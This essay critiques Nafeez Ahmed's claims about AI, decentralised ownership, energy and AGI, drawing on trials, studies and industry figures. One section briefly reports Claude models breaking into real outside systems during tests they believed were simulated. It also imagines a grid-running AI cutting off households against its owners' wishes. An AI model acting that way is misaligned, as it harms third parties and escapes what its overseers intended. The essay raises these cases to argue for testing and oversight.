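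A trial in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025 was much closer to real politics. Local leaders asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city's population, took part online. They submitted around 4,000 ideas and voted on one another's more than a million times. Software from Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won the support of over 80% of the people who voted on them.

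Both trials support Ahmed's hope that AI can help large numbers of people find common ground. The 56% preference is modest, but a model can mediate for thousands of groups at once, and there aren't enough skilled human mediators to do that. But people chose to take part in the Kentucky trial, so they may not have represented the city. Voting on short statements also involves much less learning and argument than a citizens' assembly.

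Neither trial gave participants the power to make binding decisions. The British groups only had to agree on wording, and the officials in Kentucky remained free to ignore what residents wanted. Google also supplied the AI in both trials. Citizens who rely on one company's model to summarise their views have to trust that company, which matters most when they are discussing how to regulate it.

### The scheme applied to one week's news

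Ahmed applied his framework to current events in *When Systems Crack*, a newsletter bulletin about the week around 1 August 2025, sorting the news into signs that the old order is breaking down and signs that a new one is forming. *Be first to the future*, the index of essays in Age of Transformation, lists no titles about AI between that bulletin and the announcement of the move to Phase Shift.

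Three of the stories bear on his demands:

- China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Ahmed sees this as a bid to write the rules of the next world system, with the state coordinating AI instead of leaving it to the market.
- Google and Microsoft signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Ahmed takes this as a sign that European rules are shaping companies worldwide.
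- Canada reached a C$99 million agreement with the Muscowpetung Saulteaux Nation, an Indigenous community. Ahmed reports that the money will fund 30 years of prairie restoration, with Indigenous governance built into the project.

The Canadian project fits Ahmed's demands best because it gives a particular community money and authority to restore particular land. The other two fit much less well. Beijing's plan for state-coordinated AI is hardly decentralised, yet Ahmed includes it among changes "bubbling up from the margins". He also lists Microsoft's $4 trillion valuation as a sign of the new economy blossoming, although it shows a few shareholders gaining enormously from AI. He warns that such valuations are fragile, but if state control and corporate concentration can both count as progress towards a distributed order, his framework gives little guidance about which changes to support.

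The bulletin also contains factual errors. Ahmed blames the Biden administration for cancelling all the federal areas set aside for offshore wind, but Donald Trump had been president since January, and the same bulletin mentions an order Trump signed that week. Ahmed also reports that Lithuania's prime minister, Ingrida Šimonytė, had resigned over a scandal, but she had left office in 2024, and the prime minister who resigned was Gintautas Paluckas. Ahmed's claim that China's plan outlined export restrictions also looks mistaken, because the plan mainly called for international cooperation on infrastructure, standards and safety. With this many errors in one issue, the details of the Canadian restoration plan need checking before anyone uses it as a model.

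### Who would make it happen?

The main objection to Ahmed's programme is that he describes the society he wants without explaining who would bring it about. The people he wants to take power from have money, lawyers and political influence, and they have good reasons to resist. In the *Foresight* draft, he calls the failure to understand the phase shift the "biggest obstacle" to an age of abundance. But an oil company may understand the shift and still oppose it because it would lose money.

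Ahmed does recognise entrenched interests in *Beyond the Blob*, where he argues that housebuilders profit from scarcity and homeowners vote to preserve it. He doesn't explain how that understanding would change their minds. His newsletter, Age of Transformation, is partly aimed at investors and offers them a "strategic edge" over Wall Street and the City of London. Investors could speed up the spread of solar power, but they have less reason to support giving away ownership.

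Ahmed's best argument is that falling energy returns and cheaper renewables are already weakening the old order, so reformers don't have to defeat it at full strength. He points out that Centrica, the parent company of British Gas, lost three-quarters of its market value after the financial crisis even though customers' bills rose. As investors move their money, old companies lose influence and new ones gain it. Small local projects can then connect and spread until they change whole regions. Solar power suits this strategy because households can install panels without waiting for a change of national government.

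The answer is partly convincing for energy, though the cancelled offshore wind areas show how much damage a hostile government can still do. Crisis may also strengthen opponents of change, since Ahmed himself expects frightened societies to fall back on familiar ideas and try to revive the industrial order.

The answer is much weaker for AI. Declining returns from oil wells may weaken oil companies, but Microsoft and Nvidia have been growing richer, and Ahmed presents their rise as part of the new economy. His energy proposal has natural supporters, such as solar installers, battery makers and households that want to sell power, who would all benefit soon after the law passed. Shared ownership of AI needs its own coalition. Workers who expect AI to replace them would be obvious candidates, but Ahmed describes them mainly as a future underclass and gives them no part in bringing about the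 change.

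## Does the case survive more capable and more concentrated AI?

Because Ahmed thinks AI will never have general intelligence of its own, he can treat it as a tool whose effects depend on who owns it. He gave his reasons in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information* (2023), published shortly before his essay on the five information disruptions. He was answering fears that AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the full range of human cognitive abilities, and then improve itself until nobody could control it. Ahmed called AGI a "fantasy" and thought people should worry instead about companies and governments using AI to manipulate information.

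### The argument against AGI

Ahmed takes his first argument from Erik Larson, a machine learning engineer who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Larson distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all metals expand when heated, this iron rod will too. Induction infers a pattern from many cases, as when a program learns to recognise a cat from thousands of labelled photographs. Abduction means guessing an explanation for something puzzling. Newton could watch apples fall and the moon circle the earth, but he couldn't see gravity, so he had to come up with the idea.

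According to Larson, machine learning only does induction. More data and faster computers make it better at finding patterns but never let it form explanations, which requires abduction. Nobody has a good theory of how people do abduction, so nobody knows how to build it into a machine. Larson thinks that combining deduction with induction won't produce it either. Ahmed infers that language models can't create fundamentally new knowledge, because they only predict which words should come next from what people have already written.

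His second argument comes from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in the language, tools and institutions of a civilisation. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop this intelligence, even if their brains are healthy. Improving a brain on its own would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce more. Chollet used this to argue that AI could not improve itself in a runaway loop. Ahmed goes further and says that the whole idea of general intelligence is flawed.

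Ahmed also wrote that the technology behind chatbots was "already peaking", since each larger model cost more and improved less. GPT-4 had cost OpenAI over $100 million, and he said this was why the company wasn't working on a fifth generation. He quoted Sam Altman, who had told an audience in April 2023 that the era of giant models was ending and added, "We'll make them better in other ways."

This is hard to reconcile with Ahmed's next essay, which said that AI's disruption was only beginning and predicted "exponentially improving capabilities" until 2030. Perhaps he meant that AI would become cheaper and find more uses while its basic abilities levelled off, but in that case he should have forecast only falling costs.

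### What has failed since 2023

Ahmed's claim about peaking was the first to fail. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked that model second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Altman's remark proved more accurate than Ahmed's reading of it, because developers did find other ways to improve their models, including training them to reason at length before answering. These reasoning models are still language models with further training, though Ahmed could argue that they are a different technology from the one he described, since he had allowed for new avenues of research.

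Larson's argument faced a harder test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

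Checking a proof is deduction, but finding one also requires guessing which of endless possible intermediate results might be true and worth proving. This is very close to Larson's account of abduction, in which people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities". Either Claude can do something like abduction, or a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for 167 years didn't require it. In both cases, Ahmed's claim that this kind of AI can't create fundamentally new knowledge is wrong.

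A narrower version of the argument is still open, because the proof doesn't show that AI could have thought of gravity. A computer can easily reject wrong guesses in mathematics, but a theory about stars or economies needs evidence that may take years to collect, and several theories may fit the same evidence. Alpöge's guidance also makes it hard to say how much Claude could have done alone. AI falls short of AGI in more ordinary ways too. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

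Chollet's premise has held up much better than the conclusion Ahmed drew from it. Claude learned from centuries of mathematical writing and used a proof language that many people had spent years developing, so its intelligence is a good example of one that depends on a civilisation. But if intelligence is stored in books and tools, a machine that can read the books and use the tools can draw on it too. A language model is almost the opposite of a child who grows up in the wild, because human culture is nearly all it has. Chollet himself doesn't regard AGI as a fantasy, and in 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build it.

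Ahmed also appeals to the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem of consciousness", the question of why physical processes in the brain come with subjective experience. A proof about prime numbers has no bearing on this, and Ahmed may well be right that chatbots feel nothing. But the passage he quotes from Chalmers works against his argument. Chalmers says that we could explain everything the mind does and still not know why experience goes with it. If ability can exist without experience, a machine might have every human cognitive ability and no inner life, and it would still count as AGI.

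Ahmed's reasons for ruling out AGI no longer hold, and his theory needs to allow for it, although none of this shows that AGI is close.

### Human control as a further condition

Weaker AI can also cause trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests they had been told were simulations.

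Ahmed wrote in 2023 that AI reflects human ideas and decisions back at people and has no "real agency". That may be true, but it wouldn't have helped the owners of those systems. The models attacked real targets without being AGI and without anyone intending it, so someone who rejects AGI still has to deal with AI that does things its users don't want.

This adds a condition to Ahmed's case for renewal. Suppose a city does everything he recommends. Its residents own the solar panels, batteries and computers, and a citizens' assembly decides that AI should run the local grid with as little ecological damage as possible. The AI might do this by cutting off households whose demand is awkward to meet, which nobody on the assembly wanted. Ownership and values determine what people ask AI to do, but they don't guarantee that the AI will do what was asked. The residents would also have to test and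 monitor the system and keep the ability to run the grid without it.

Decentralisation makes some of this harder. A large company can employ specialists to monitor its models, while most local cooperatives couldn't afford to. The company can also withdraw a model from its own servers if it discovers a dangerous flaw, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

An AI failure in one town needn't affect the next if the two use different systems. But if a thousand towns download the same model, they share its flaws, and their systems could all fail at once. Ahmed's decentralised order would therefore need a variety of AI systems as well as local ownership. It would probably also need a shared body to do the testing that individual towns can't pay for.

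### Who controls information?

Ahmed sees the existential danger in what Chollet calls the "highly scalable manipulation of human behaviour". Societies facing several crises at once need to understand them to respond well. Ahmed argues that if governments and companies use AI to distort that understanding, societies will respond badly and civilisation could collapse.

The newer evidence supports the first part of this. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. They showed that developers can make a model up to 51% more persuasive by training it specifically to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. However, the researchers measured changes of opinion after a conversation that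 people had agreed to have, which are far less serious than the collapse of a civilisation.

The same study complicates Ahmed's focus on the powerful. With the right training, a small model that anybody could download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Giving more people control of AI would therefore also give more people the means to manipulate others. The largest companies still have one big advantage because they already have the audience, while a fringe group that builds a persuasive chatbot has to get millions of people to talk to it.

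If Ahmed is wrong about AGI, his concern about control becomes more serious. A company that owned the only AI with general intelligence would have far more power than one that owned a good chatbot. Somebody worried about concentrated power therefore has good reason to take AGI seriously, although Ahmed presents the two dangers as competing for the public's attention.

Since 2025 Ahmed has written more about the people around AI than about the technology. In *How Nazi Race Science Conquered the White House* (2025), he draws on his book *Alt Reich* to argue that a rebranded form of eugenics spread from bloggers to Silicon Valley's elite and then into American politics. That December he extended the argument to AI research in *How Epstein Channelled Race Science and ‘Climate Culling’ Into Silicon Valley’s AI* (Byline Times, 2025), which traces money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted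 sex offender, to several researchers and institutions working on AI. Ahmed concludes that ideas about who deserves power that circulated in these networks now shape the technology.

The payments and emails are evidence of whom Epstein funded and what some people in his circle wrote, but they are much weaker evidence about the technology. To support his conclusion, Ahmed would have to show that one of these ideas influenced a product or a company's policy, and he doesn't do so in the article.

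He calls the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and progress accelerates out of control, "hypothetical" in that article, but he doesn't return to his claim that AGI is impossible. A published change of view is hard to find, and the AI page of Age of Transformation lists only the two essays from 2023. When Ahmed announced the newsletter's move to Phase Shift, he promised to cover in depth "how to navigate the rise of AI", which would be a good opportunity to revisit the claim.

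### Distributed use, concentrated production

In 2023 Ahmed claimed that the best designs for the new technologies would themselves push society "from centralised control to distributed networks". This is a claim about engineering and economics, so it can be tested separately from his hopes about values.

Solar power fits the claim well. A panel on a roof works much like one in a solar farm, so a household can generate electricity without the scale of a power company. In *The Last Empire*, Ahmed gives the example of Pakistan, which added as much as 33 gigawatts of solar in four or five years.

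Using AI is becoming a little like this, because the cost of a given level of performance is falling quickly. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model by downloading its trained parameters. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) described a congressional report which found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese open-weight models. The companies like them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. A local cooperative could use them for the same reasons.

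The cooperative would still depend on the developer for the next version. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, the cooperative could keep using the one it had but would gradually fall behind. Governments can also restrict the use of these models. The Republican committee chairs who wrote the report regard the trend as a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

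Making a leading model is very different from running one, and so far only a few companies can afford to make one. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* observes that the main players hardly changed over two years in which the market had seemed ready for disruption. OpenAI and Anthropic, which looked like challengers, relied on backing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

The sums have since grown, and no energy cooperative could compete with them. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. New Left Review reports an estimate by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia,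 that data centres cost $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's latest fundraising round, at $122 billion, would pay for about one and a half gigawatts at most.

Electricity use shows the same contrast with rooftop solar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) estimated that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, has a capacity of 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as three million British homes, and cooling would add to that. If solar panels produce a fifth of their maximum output on average, Colossus 2 would need about 4.7 gigawatts of them, a seventh of everything Pakistan installed, plus batteries for the night.

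AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of every kind used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption, and projected about 945 by 2030. Inglesant (2026), in *The AI surge*, warns that this rapid expansion is happening while governments continue to deregulate. Some forecasts of demand are probably too high, because developers often apply to several places for the same project. McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, cites an estimate that there are five or ten requests to connect to the grid for every data centre that will be built. For Ahmed's argument, the location of the demand matters as much as the total. A few enormous sites need large power stations or long transmission lines, and their owners can outbid nearby communities.

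### Why the internet is a bad precedent

Ahmed's reply to such evidence is that big platforms came to dominate the internet because it developed within a centralised, hierarchical organising system. He would expect the same to happen to AI unless that system changes first.

The reply makes his theory consistent, but it means he has to give up the claim about design. The internet is about as distributed as a technology can be, yet a handful of companies still took over most of what people do on it. If that much distribution wasn't enough, then distributed technology only weakly encourages distributed power, and people who want distributed power will have to pursue it mainly through politics.

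His explanation is also incomplete. People join the social network their friends already use, so the biggest one tends to grow, and this would happen even in a society with much better values. AI concentrates because training a leading model is extremely expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so one producer can serve a huge number of users while smaller rivals struggle to recover their costs. A change in worldview wouldn't alter these economics, but public funding for shared models might, as could rules that force the largest companies to open their systems to others.

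### Could a crash break up the industry?

In *The Last Empire*, written in March 2026, Ahmed warned that high oil prices and record debt could set off a financial crisis, with "bubble bursts across the AI sector". Three years earlier he had described the AI disruption as unstoppable without a major global catastrophe. The two statements are compatible, because investors can lose their money on a technology that still spreads widely, as many did with railways.

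In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025), the economist Servaas Storm argues that adding more data, chips and money won't lead to AGI and that the investment bubble will therefore burst. The advances of 2026 make the technical claim look less secure, although they don't prove that scaling leads to AGI. They do little to settle the financial claim, because a model can prove a famous theorem and still earn less than it cost to build.

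A crash could help Ahmed's cause, because chips and data centres would sell for much less than they cost, and universities, cities or cooperatives might be able to afford them. But the most likely buyers would be the companies with the most cash, such as Google and Microsoft, so the industry could end up more concentrated. In the same essay, Ahmed calls for "wider ownership of productive assets" but does not mention AI. A government that wanted the public to own some of this equipment would need the money and legal powers ready before prices fell.
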